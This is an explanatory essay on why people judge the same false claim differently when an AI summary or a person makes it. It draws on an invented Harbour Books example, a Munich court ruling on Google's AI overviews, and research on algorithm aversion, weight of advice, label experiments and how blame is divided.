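# Why the same error is judged differently when a person or a machine states it

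## One false claim, several kinds of speaker

People judge an error partly by who made it. The same false sentence can damage a machine's credibility more than a person's, or less. Who states it can also affect whether readers return to the source, whom they hold at fault, or how careful they think the source should have been. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, traces research comparing people and machines to a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that some clinicians preferred human diagnoses to statistical ones that were better on average.

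Meehl's formulas produced scores and categories, but current AI systems write sentences, which is how people normally tell each other things. People learn much of what they know by being told, as Robin Hill notes in Communications of the ACM. Philosophers call this testimony, and it covers everything from one's own birthday to the way to a restaurant. Hill then asks who is speaking when a chatbot tells someone something. AI summaries, such as the overview above a page of search results, raise the same question every day. An AI summary is a text that an AI system generates from one or more sources.

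### Harbour Books

In an invented case, a law firm publishes a web page that warns of billing fraud at a company called Harbour Listings. Harbour Books is a different company with a similar name and honest invoices. The two are confused, which produces the false claim "Harbour Books is known for billing fraud." This claim could reach a customer in at least four ways.

- A colleague remarks over lunch, "Harbour Books is known for billing fraud."
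- A colleague remarks over lunch, "A website says Harbour Books is known for billing fraud."
- A newspaper prints the sentence in an article about booksellers.
- The customer types the company's name into a search engine, and the AI summary above the results contains the sentence, with a link to the law firm's page.

A real case almost exactly matches the last of these examples. In May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop showing AI overviews containing the claim that a publishing house "is known for dubious business practices". The first linked source, a law firm's article about other companies, did not mention the publisher. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the falsehood was "ordinary enough"; the unusual part was the court's theory of why Google was liable for it.

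The colleague who says it outright makes an *assertion*. She presents the claim as true and becomes answerable for its truth. If Harbour Books turns out to be honest, she was wrong, even if she can explain the mistake by saying "I read it somewhere." The colleague who mentions the website makes a *relay*. She passes on what a named source says and is answerable only for reporting it correctly, though "a website" barely names the source. Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement an assertion, but the two colleagues have plainly taken on different duties. The AI summary is harder to classify because its sentence has the grammar of an assertion, while the link beside it looks like the mark of a relay.

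Two different standards go with the two duties. A claim is *true* if it is correct about the world, whatever the source says. It is *faithful* if the source that the text claims to report supports it, whether or not the source is right. The two can come apart in either direction:

| | Harbour Books overbills its customers | Harbour Books is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The page accuses Harbour Books | faithful and true | faithful but false |
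| The page accuses only Harbour Listings | unfaithful, true by luck | unfaithful and false |

The invented case and the Munich one both belong in the bottom right corner, so the second colleague can't defend herself by saying "I only told you what the website said." That would be a decent defence if the website had accused Harbour Books, but it hadn't. She failed even at the lighter duty she took on, to report accurately what it said.

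The standards also differ in what it takes to check them. Someone would have to look into the company's billing to find out whether the claim is true, but would only have to read one web page to find out whether it is faithful. Munich Regional Court I relied on this point, noting that Google could compare the overview with its source pages without contacting anyone who ran them.

### What people are judging

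Once the customer learns that the claim was false, she might judge several different things, which are easy to confuse.

One is whether to use the source again, and how much. *Reliance* is how far someone's decision follows the advice or statement they received. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the two do not rise and fall together, since people also rely on things to save time or effort. A customer with little faith in AI summaries may still act on one and cancel her order with Harbour Books, because checking it would take an afternoon.

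She may also ask who caused the error. The law firm helped cause it in all four versions, because without its page there would have been nothing to mix up, but nobody would think the firm had done anything wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causing a harm as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. People still infer responsibility from causation. The paper cites NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because readers take it to imply blame.

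*Blame* is moral criticism of an agent for a wrong. *Liability* is a legal duty to stop, correct or pay for a harm. The Munich order imposes a duty to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Liability can vary widely even when the judgment of fault stays the same. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American law in which a victim loses $100,000 and the jury finds her 1% at fault. She can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence.

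The same researchers asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of it on the AI system itself. (The researchers use "blame" to mean legal fault, which is narrower than moral criticism.) An AI system can't be held liable, because it is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money. When the researchers explained this and asked for a new division, the jurors often moved part of the AI system's share to its user or to the victim. So even if we measured precisely whom people fault, we still wouldn't know who would end up paying.

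Finally, people judge how accurate the source should have been. Few would expect the colleague to ring Harbour Books before lunch, but many would probably expect it of the newspaper. Someone can hold a source to a high standard and still blame it very little for a particular slip.

A study of one of these judgments does not establish how people make another. Sometimes the judgments agree. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty participants rated an AI system well above its human user both as a cause of the outcome (80 against 42) and as deserving blame (78 against 45). But the judgments can also differ. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, that asked separately about eight senses of responsibility. Participants rated AI and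 human agents much alike on cause (the agent's decision "led to" the result), blame (the agent "should be blamed") and liability (the agent should compensate those harmed). Participants gave humans clearly more responsibility when asked whose task it was to protect the defendant's rights, or who ought to make sure that happened, a difference that a study of blame alone would have missed.

An AI label can also affect some judgments about a text more than others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, half of them with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, a small effect. It also lowered interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it, which is presumably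 the result that matters most to someone worried about AI propaganda.

### The label experiment

That last study is a *label experiment*, the main tool in this field. Researchers show the same piece of output to two randomly assigned groups, tell one that a person produced it and the other that a machine did, and compare their reactions. Wang and colleagues used a variant in which the second group saw no label. In the Harbour Books example, one group would read the sentence labelled "written by a journalist" and the other would read it labelled "generated by an AI system". Because both groups read the same sentence, its quality can't explain a difference in their reactions.

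In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a programming tutorial with feedback on their code. One language model wrote all the feedback from one prompt template, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human teaching assistant. People usually take longer to respond than machines, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the label with that of the wait. Morris and Maes therefore had half of the AI-label group wait five seconds and the other half sixty, while everyone in the human-label group waited sixty. Within the AI-label group, people who waited sixty seconds wrote more complex programs than those who waited five. Among participants who waited sixty seconds, those who believed the feedback came from a human spent about 28% longer on the task, though this result falls short of the stricter threshold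 the researchers had set to allow for testing several outcomes. They did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful, so here too the difference in behavior was not matched by a significant difference in ratings.

The qualifier "who believed" matters because 23 of the 50 people in the human-label group did not believe the label. Those 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who had the same wait and an honest AI label. An experimenter can assign labels at random but can't control whether people believe them, so it's unclear whether disbelief caused the poor results.

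The measured effect of an AI label also depends on what it is compared with. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), where people judged online comments, average trust was 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 for those with an AI label and 2.71 for those with no label. Trust was therefore lower with the AI label than with the human label, but not significantly different from trust with no label. People's confidence in their own judgment did not vary with the label. The experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also compared AI, human and no labels, but it presented both sources as experts, calling one an "expert AI model" and the other a "policy expert".

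Every experiment of this kind has a deeper limit. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that people who learn one thing about a scenario also revise their beliefs about others. If a country is described as "a democracy", they become more likely to picture it in Europe, so an experimenter who meant to vary one feature has varied several. The label "Generated by an AI system" probably works the same way. It may suggest that no editor saw the sentence, that the software invents things, or that thousands of other people are reading the same sentence.

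Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found across two experiments with 4,976 people that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. A "false" label had about three times the effect. In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the "AI-generated" label meant. The label had no significant effect when it meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or drafted an article from a journalist's sources. When it meant that AI had picked the topic and written everything, the effect was about as large as with no explanation. This suggests that people who got no explanation assumed AI had done all the work.

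There are partial remedies. Dafoe and colleagues found that spelling out a scenario's background details helps, but only for those details and ones closely tied to them. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract does not help. The researchers also recommend asking participants about things the label should not affect. For example, a Harbour Books experiment could ask how many people had checked the sentence before it appeared. If the two groups answer differently, the label has affected their beliefs about more than the author's identity.

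### Putting a number on reliance

The usual measure of reliance comes from a simple set-up with three steps. A participant makes an estimate, then receives advice from a person or an algorithm, then gives a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that she covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A woman guesses that Harbour Books received 100 billing complaints last year. An adviser says 140, and she revises her guess to 110. Her weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way to the adviser's figure. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

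By the standards of this research, 0.25 is a little low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People generally prefer their own first guess, whoever is advising them, so a low weight for a machine's advice means little without a figure for the same advice from a person. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people give a machine's advice less weight than a person's although it is as good or better, and "algorithm appreciation" when people give the same advice more weight if it is labelled as coming from an algorithm.

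The measure can fall below 0 or exceed 1. If the participant had gone down to 90, her score would be −0.25, and if she had overshot to 150, it would be 1.25. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that such values can occur, and that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With advice of 101, a final answer of 105 would score 5. Leffrang caps scores at 1 and ignores the direction of movement. This limits extreme scores, but it gives someone who moves from 100 down to 90 the same 0.25 as someone who moves up to 110. Averages can also mislead, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes. A group mean of 0.25 could come from everyone moving a quarter of the way to the advice, or from one person in four adopting it completely while the rest ignore it.

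Nor does the number show whether the participant was right to move. If the true figure is 100 complaints, even 0.25 was too much.

### When a difference is a mistake

Suppose a careful experiment finds that people stop reading the AI summary after the Harbour Books error but keep reading the newspaper. That finding alone wouldn't show that they are making a mistake, because judging the two sources differently is a mistake only if nothing relevant differs between them.

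In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) apply much the same reasoning to accuracy. Preferring a human forecaster looks like a serious mistake if the algorithm is more accurate, may or may not be a mistake if nobody knows which is more accurate, and is not a mistake if the human is more accurate. They also describe "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's. A difference between the algorithm and the person, in accuracy or in something else, could justify this reaction, even though it sounds like bias.

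The first possible explanation is that some kinds of speaker make errors more often than others. If AI summaries confuse companies more often than newspapers do, the customer who stops relying on the summary draws a sensible conclusion, though from little evidence.

Speakers also differ in their ability to learn. If someone tells the colleague about Harbour Listings, she is unlikely to repeat the claim next week. The system's output in the Munich case also changed, but not promptly. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February, and a search on 10 February still brought up a similar text. By the time of the judgment, searches were returning summaries with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

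A machine can spread errors to far more people than a person can. A colleague who makes two hundred claims a year and gets one in a hundred wrong passes on two errors to a few coworkers. A search engine with the same error rate produces ten thousand errors in a million summaries. This difference in scale is a good reason to demand more accuracy from the provider, the company that builds or offers the system, but not a reason for a single reader to rely on a summary less, because the number of people who see a claim doesn't affect how likely it is to be false.

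The speakers also differ in who can take responsibility for the claim. The colleague can say where she read it, apologise, and tell the others it was wrong. The newspaper has an editor and a corrections column. An AI system can generate an apology on request, but Harbour Books will have to find a person or a company if it wants the record corrected or compensation for its losses.

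## How one visible error changes reliance on a machine and on a person

After the Harbour Books error, the customer has to decide whether to keep reading AI summaries or go back to asking colleagues. The best-known experiments on this kind of choice use forecasts, because researchers can measure a forecast's error exactly and so tell whether people who abandon the machine end up better or worse off.

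### Betting on the model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five studies of it. In the first, 361 people in a university lab played the role of business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' details, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

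The study began with a practice stage. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true percentile after each. A second group made no forecasts but saw the model's, and also learned the true percentile after each. A third group did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then moved on to ten new applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

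People who had watched the model were much less likely to bet on it. The reported statistics give a correlation of about 0.38 between watching the model and betting against it, when the group that saw both forecasters is compared with everyone who had never seen the model's results. Watching their own forecasts go wrong did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves. Betting on themselves cost participants money, since the model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average and their own were worth $1.38.

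Those sums are small because neither forecaster was accurate. The model missed by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. A forecast within five percentiles earned a dollar, so the earnings imply that the model hit that target about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. Someone who watched the model's 15 forecasts therefore typically saw about twelve misses, far more than a single error.

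Participants also estimated how often each forecaster would come that close:

| Believed share within five percentiles | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | about 18% |
| The participant | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | about 14% |

Everyone was far too optimistic about both forecasters. People who watched the model cut their estimate of it from 47% to 28%, which brought them closer to the truth, so there was nothing wrong with that revision in itself. But they went on believing that they would do better themselves. The people who saw both forecasters are harder to explain, because they still rated the model as the more accurate of the two. (Participants gave these estimates after placing their bets, so some may have adjusted them to fit.)

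Ratings of confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, show a similar pattern. Confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched it. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had watched only themselves, a drop that was not significant. People who had seen both were about equally confident in each. Across the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who had seen both bet on the human, so people seem to have needed to be clearly more confident in the model to bet on it.

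Pride can't be the whole explanation. In another of the studies, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Those who had watched the model were again less likely to choose it, though the correlation was weaker, at about 0.23. Overall, people were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves.

The effect shrank when the model's advantage grew. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, involved estimating each American state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Watching both forecasters still reduced betting on the model, but the correlations were only about 0.12 and 0.15. If we count only the viewers who saw the model win, the reduction was statistically significant in the larger study but not in the smaller one. In the larger study, among people who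 thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### People who have seen no error

In this work's control groups, where nobody had seen either forecaster perform, people chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) therefore object in *Algorithm appreciation* that the work doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although many later writers cite it as proof that they do.

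Their own experiments look at people with little or no experience of the adviser's errors. In the first, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the figure was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. People's confidence in their answers also rose more after advice from the algorithm. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had moved further toward the advice.

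Logg and colleagues found the same preference for the algorithm when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

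The two sets of experiments differ in how they measured reliance as well as in whether people saw errors. A bet is all or nothing, so someone will switch completely if her confidence in the model drops from slightly above her confidence in herself to slightly below it. Weight of advice would show the same drop as a small change. The large effect in the admissions study may therefore reflect a fairly modest loss of confidence among many people who had trusted the model only slightly more than themselves.

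People do not always stop relying on a machine after seeing it make an error. Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Jaap Dijkstra in which people kept siding with an "expert system" on logic problems after they had seen it err. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work on diagrams with a generative AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. This is evidence that users notice errors, as we would hope, but the study had no human assistant for comparison, so it does not show whether they would have judged a person more leniently.

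### Which tasks people give to machines

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine why people preferred AI in some experiments and humans in others. It proposes that people prefer an AI system to a human when they think both that the system is more capable at the task and that the task does not need tailoring to the individual. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, predicting next year's sales of a product would meet both conditions. A patient who thinks her case is unusual would presumably feel that diagnosis does not meet the second.

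The meta-analysis expresses preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27. Everywhere else they preferred humans by 0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks this down further, after removing eight outliers:

| Preference for AI (negative = for humans) | Little need for personalisation | Strong need for personalisation |
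|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

On average, one favourable condition alone does not help AI, but results vary widely between studies. Even in the favourable cell, the range in which most new studies' results should fall (an 80% prediction interval) runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new experiment there could still find a mild preference for humans.

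The first meta-analysis also calls for care because its "perceived capability" ratings came from a group of coders who judged how capable AI seemed at each task, not from the people in the experiments. Its articles date from 2000 to 2022, so hardly anyone in them had used a modern chatbot. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 76,142 people and finds a smaller average preference against AI, of 0.21. It describes consumers' resistance as changing quickly and often an artifact of how researchers study it.

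Most of these comparisons ask people which they prefer without first showing them a failure, so neither average measures the effect of an error. But the two conditions suggest how an error could matter so much. Reporting whether a bookseller has a record of fraud needs no personal touch, so the customer may well start in the one cell where people lean toward the machine. If the Harbour Books mistake persuades her that AI summaries are less capable than she thought, she moves to the cell below, where people lean clearly toward humans.

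### From one system to the next

The customer might also stop using another company's AI summaries, but she is much less likely to stop relying on all her colleagues because one misread a web page.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, each in a different setting, and varied only whether an AI system or a human had made the error. In all four, an AI error damaged people's view of other AI systems more than a comparable human error damaged their view of other humans. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

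Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung described the same pattern in 2022, in research on government services. People who learned that one public agency's algorithm had failed were more ready to expect another algorithm to fail than people who learned of an official's failure were to expect another official to fail. The researchers call this "algorithmic transference". They attribute it to people seeing AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are.

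The two explanations are compatible, but they explain different things. If a machine can't learn, people have reason to doubt its next answer. That gives them no reason to doubt another company's machine unless the two have something in common, so the spread of suspicion seems to also require a belief that machines are similar.

That belief is partly right. Many AI products run on the same underlying model, so a defect in the model can appear in all of them. Even separate models share some weaknesses. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The strongest models overlapped the most. Someone who sees an AI summary mix up two similar company names therefore has some reason to worry about another AI provider's summaries.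 They have much less reason to doubt a formula that calculates housing benefit, although people may well call both "AI".

### Saying sorry

Two studies on advice, as summarised by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, compared responses to an AI adviser and a human expert after each made a noticeable error and apologised. Weight of advice, a measure of reliance, fell significantly more for the AI adviser. A simple apology from the AI adviser did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence. Because both advisers apologised, the larger fall could mean that people reacted more harshly to the AI adviser's error, or that its apology did less to reassure them.

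People's stated confidence in the advice did not show the same gap between the AI adviser and the human expert, even though people with more confidence generally gave the advice more weight. In some of the label experiments, too, people's behavior and ratings did not change together.

After a machine makes an error, an explanation may do more than an apology to keep people using it. In an experiment described by TU Dortmund, 261 people used conversational AI agents that had a simulated failure. Some agents then responded in a human-like way, for example by apologising, while others explained what had produced the output or what would have changed it. Both approaches restored trust to a similar degree, but people who got explanations were significantly more likely to go on using the agent. That makes sense if users mainly want to know whether the failure will happen again, since they can learn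 almost nothing about that from a machine's apology.

Being angry about an error is also different from relying less on its source. In an experiment with 250 people, *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong) found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was mild or severe. A person may keep consulting a colleague whose error made her furious, but stop reading AI summaries after an error that barely bothered her. Blame has been studied in separate experiments and follows its own pattern.

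### An error the teacher has to notice

In the forecasting studies, the researchers displayed the true answer beside each forecast, so nobody could overlook an error. Readers of an AI summary usually have to spot mistakes themselves, and a label saying that a machine wrote the summary can make them less likely to do so.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade came from a colleague for some teachers and from an AI grader for others. It was always wrong. In the harsh version it was too low, because the student had four answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version it was too high, because the student had one answer right and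 deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the grade the student deserved.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's label | AI label | Estimated effect of AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: proposed 5, fair 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: proposed 5, fair 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

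When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI grader. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by about 14%. By either measure, the AI label lowered the student's grade by two or three tenths of a point out of ten, which is small for one exercise but would add up if a school graded everything this way.

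For lenient grades there was no significant difference, but the interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a separate test on all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters. Teachers corrected less of the error in the lenient version, whoever had proposed the grade.

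It isn't clear why the AI label protected harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to the AI grader's higher perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, and the researchers call this part of the analysis suggestive. A simpler possibility is that teachers see a strict machine as competent and a generous one as faulty.

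People who doubt a machine in general can still accept a particular mistake it makes. On average, these teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain.

Not all experts defer to AI as the teachers did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found no improvement in their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although the two overlapped.

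The teachers' experiment is compatible with the admissions one, because teachers saw a single grade, nobody told them it was wrong, and the researchers never asked whether they would use the same grader again. An AI label may make an error less likely to be noticed, but more damaging to the machine's reputation once somebody does notice it. This is a guess, because no experiment here followed the same people through both steps.

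### Why one error might cost a machine more

The most popular explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, and people do sometimes expect too much of them. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true numbers were 6 for the model and 2 for the people.

But the same study also gives evidence against a simple version of this idea. People who watched the model halved their expectation of it, from 30 to 15, and people who watched only themselves lowered their expectation of themselves by about the same proportion, from 17 to 8. Every group also thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, which contradicts the theory that people choose humans because only a human has a real chance of perfection. In the smaller airline study, participants who had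 watched the model rated it against their expectations at an average of 2.99 on a five-point scale, almost exactly "as expected", so they do not seem to have felt let down. High expectations may still make an error more informative, as the arithmetic below shows.

Another explanation is that people think machines can't learn. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Across four studies, participants rated the human better at learning from mistakes (averages of 3.7 to 3.9) and at getting better with practice (3.6 to 3.9). They rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Dai and colleagues also point to learning. Neither result establishes a cause, which would require an experiment that changes the belief, for example by telling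 half the participants that the system retrains after every error.

Whether or not the belief that people can improve influenced participants' choices, it did not help them in the admissions task. In the study where all 206 participants made 15 practice forecasts with feedback, their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterward. The paid round gave no feedback, so they could not learn more during it.

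The belief that copies share faults could explain why suspicion spreads from one AI system to another, but not why people abandon the model they watched make the error, because no other copy was involved. A good test would hold the error constant and tell people that the second system is the same model from the same company, a different model from that company, or unconnected to the first. If suspicion fell as the connection weakened, people would be reasoning about shared faults, but if it stayed the same, they would be responding mostly to the label "AI".

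Beliefs about accuracy may not fully explain the change in reliance. In the original studies, watching the model perform reduced betting on it by more than the drop in confidence could explain. Dietvorst's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some may have thought their adjustments would fix the errors, but a wish for control would produce the same result. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting of the decision had a larger effect, 0.55, and the paper suggests telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Doing so doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, though it may change what people believe about its accuracy.

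### How much one error should count

Even if the customer had no theory about machines and simply updated her beliefs by the rules of probability, she might react more strongly to the machine's error than to the colleague's.

Suppose a user thinks an AI summary system is probably sound, with an error rate of 1%, but allows a 5% chance that it is faulty, with an error rate of 30%. She thinks her colleague is probably competent, which for a person means an error rate of 10%, but allows a 5% chance that he is poor, with an error rate of 30%. Each then makes one error.

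| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate beforehand | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45% | 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11% |
| Probability of being the bad kind, after one error | (0.05 × 30%) / 2.45% = 61% | (0.05 × 30%) / 11% = 14% |
| Expected error rate afterward | 0.39 × 1% + 0.61 × 30% = 18.8% | 0.86 × 10% + 0.14 × 30% = 12.7% |

The middle row applies Bayes' rule, dividing the probability that a source is bad and makes an error by the total probability of an error. The customer initially gave the machine and the colleague the same 5% chance of being bad, and a bad machine errs no more often than a bad colleague. Her conclusions differ only because she expects a good machine to err less often than a good colleague. A faulty machine is thirty times as likely to err as a sound one, so an error is strong evidence of a fault. An error is weaker evidence against a colleague,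 because competent people often make mistakes and a poor colleague is only three times as likely to err.

After a single error, the machine goes from looking more than four times as reliable as the colleague to looking less reliable. If the customer's starting beliefs are reasonable, she is right to switch. This is a reasonable form of the asymmetrical forgiveness that Sunstein and Gaffe describe, and it doesn't require any dislike of machines.

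If a second AI system were certain to share the first one's condition, its expected error rate would also rise to 18.8%. If there were an even chance that it shared that condition or was unrelated, its expected error rate would be 10.6%, halfway between 18.8% and the original 2.45%. The customer usually has no comparable reason to think that two human colleagues both perform poorly.

All of this depends on the assumption that sound AI summaries have a 1% error rate. If they err as often as competent colleagues, the machine's column becomes identical to the person's, and she is wrong to update more on the machine's error. An error is then much weaker evidence about the particular system, because she should have expected errors. Updating too much seems to be the more common danger with forecasts, where even the best model misses most of the time.

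A few more answers can also reverse the conclusion. If the machine and the colleague each follow their error with four correct answers, her expected error rate falls to 9.2% for the machine, against 11.1% for the colleague, and the machine is ahead again. If she had seen one error in fifteen answers from the machine, she should expect an error rate of about 1.4%, lower than before she saw any answers. Someone who remembers the error but forgets the fourteen correct answers will greatly overestimate the machine's error rate.

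People in the admissions and airline studies who watched both forecasters had even less excuse for betting against the model. They didn't need to guess how often a sound model errs, because they had seen ten or fifteen results from each forecaster. They were right to think less of the model than they had at the start, but they were betting on which forecaster was better, and 610 of the 741 people in this position across the five studies had seen the model do better.

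People who watched only the model had a better excuse, since they had no human record to compare it with. But a model's repeated misses are a sign that the task is hard, which should lower expectations of every forecaster. People in the admissions study barely made this inference. Those who had watched the model fail rated their own chances at 33%, not significantly below the control group's 37%. Those who had watched themselves fail expected just as much of the model as the control group did. Both groups blamed each miss on the forecaster, though much of the error came from the difficulty of predicting a student's career from an application form.

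## How blame is divided when a machine makes the mistake

A forecaster who misjudges a student's career has made an error but hasn't wronged anyone. The people who bet against the admissions model had lost confidence in it, which is very different from condemning it. But the sentence about Harbour Books is a false accusation of fraud, and the company's owner will want to know who is to blame.

### The steps to blame

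In 2014 the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe proposed a "path model" of how people get from a bad event to blame. Roughly, people ask these questions in order:

1. Did something happen that breaks a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent have a good reason? If not, did the agent have a duty to prevent it, and could the agent have foreseen and prevented it?

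Suppose the colleague says over lunch that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud. The claim is false, and a customer cancels an order because of it. If she confused two names, people will ask whether she should have checked and how hard that would have been. If she owns a rival bookshop, they will ask why she said it.

The AI summary breaks the same norm, but the later questions are harder to answer. A company built the software that produced the sentence. Few people would suspect the software of a grudge. Saying that software had a duty to check also sounds odd, so people may look for a person or company that had one.

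*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the model on 2,647 people. Each read a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy intersection, involving either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the driver or car. They then learned whether the driver or car wanted the crash, intended it, could have foreseen it, was good at driving and tried to prevent it. The researchers randomly varied each of these five facts.

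At first, people blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8). Once they knew the five facts, average blame rose to 72.9 and the difference between car and driver disappeared. Most of the facts affected blame for both in much the same way, and an effort to prevent the crash lowered it for both. The exception was evidence that the crash was intentional, which added about 12 points to the taxi driver's blame and 6 to the car's, though the researchers call this difference negligible.

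Inability is normally an excuse, but people blamed bad drivers 4.6 points more than good ones. The researchers suspect that participants took inability to mean poor driving skill in general, not that the agent couldn't have avoided this crash. If so, "it often makes mistakes" may be a poor excuse for an AI summary too.

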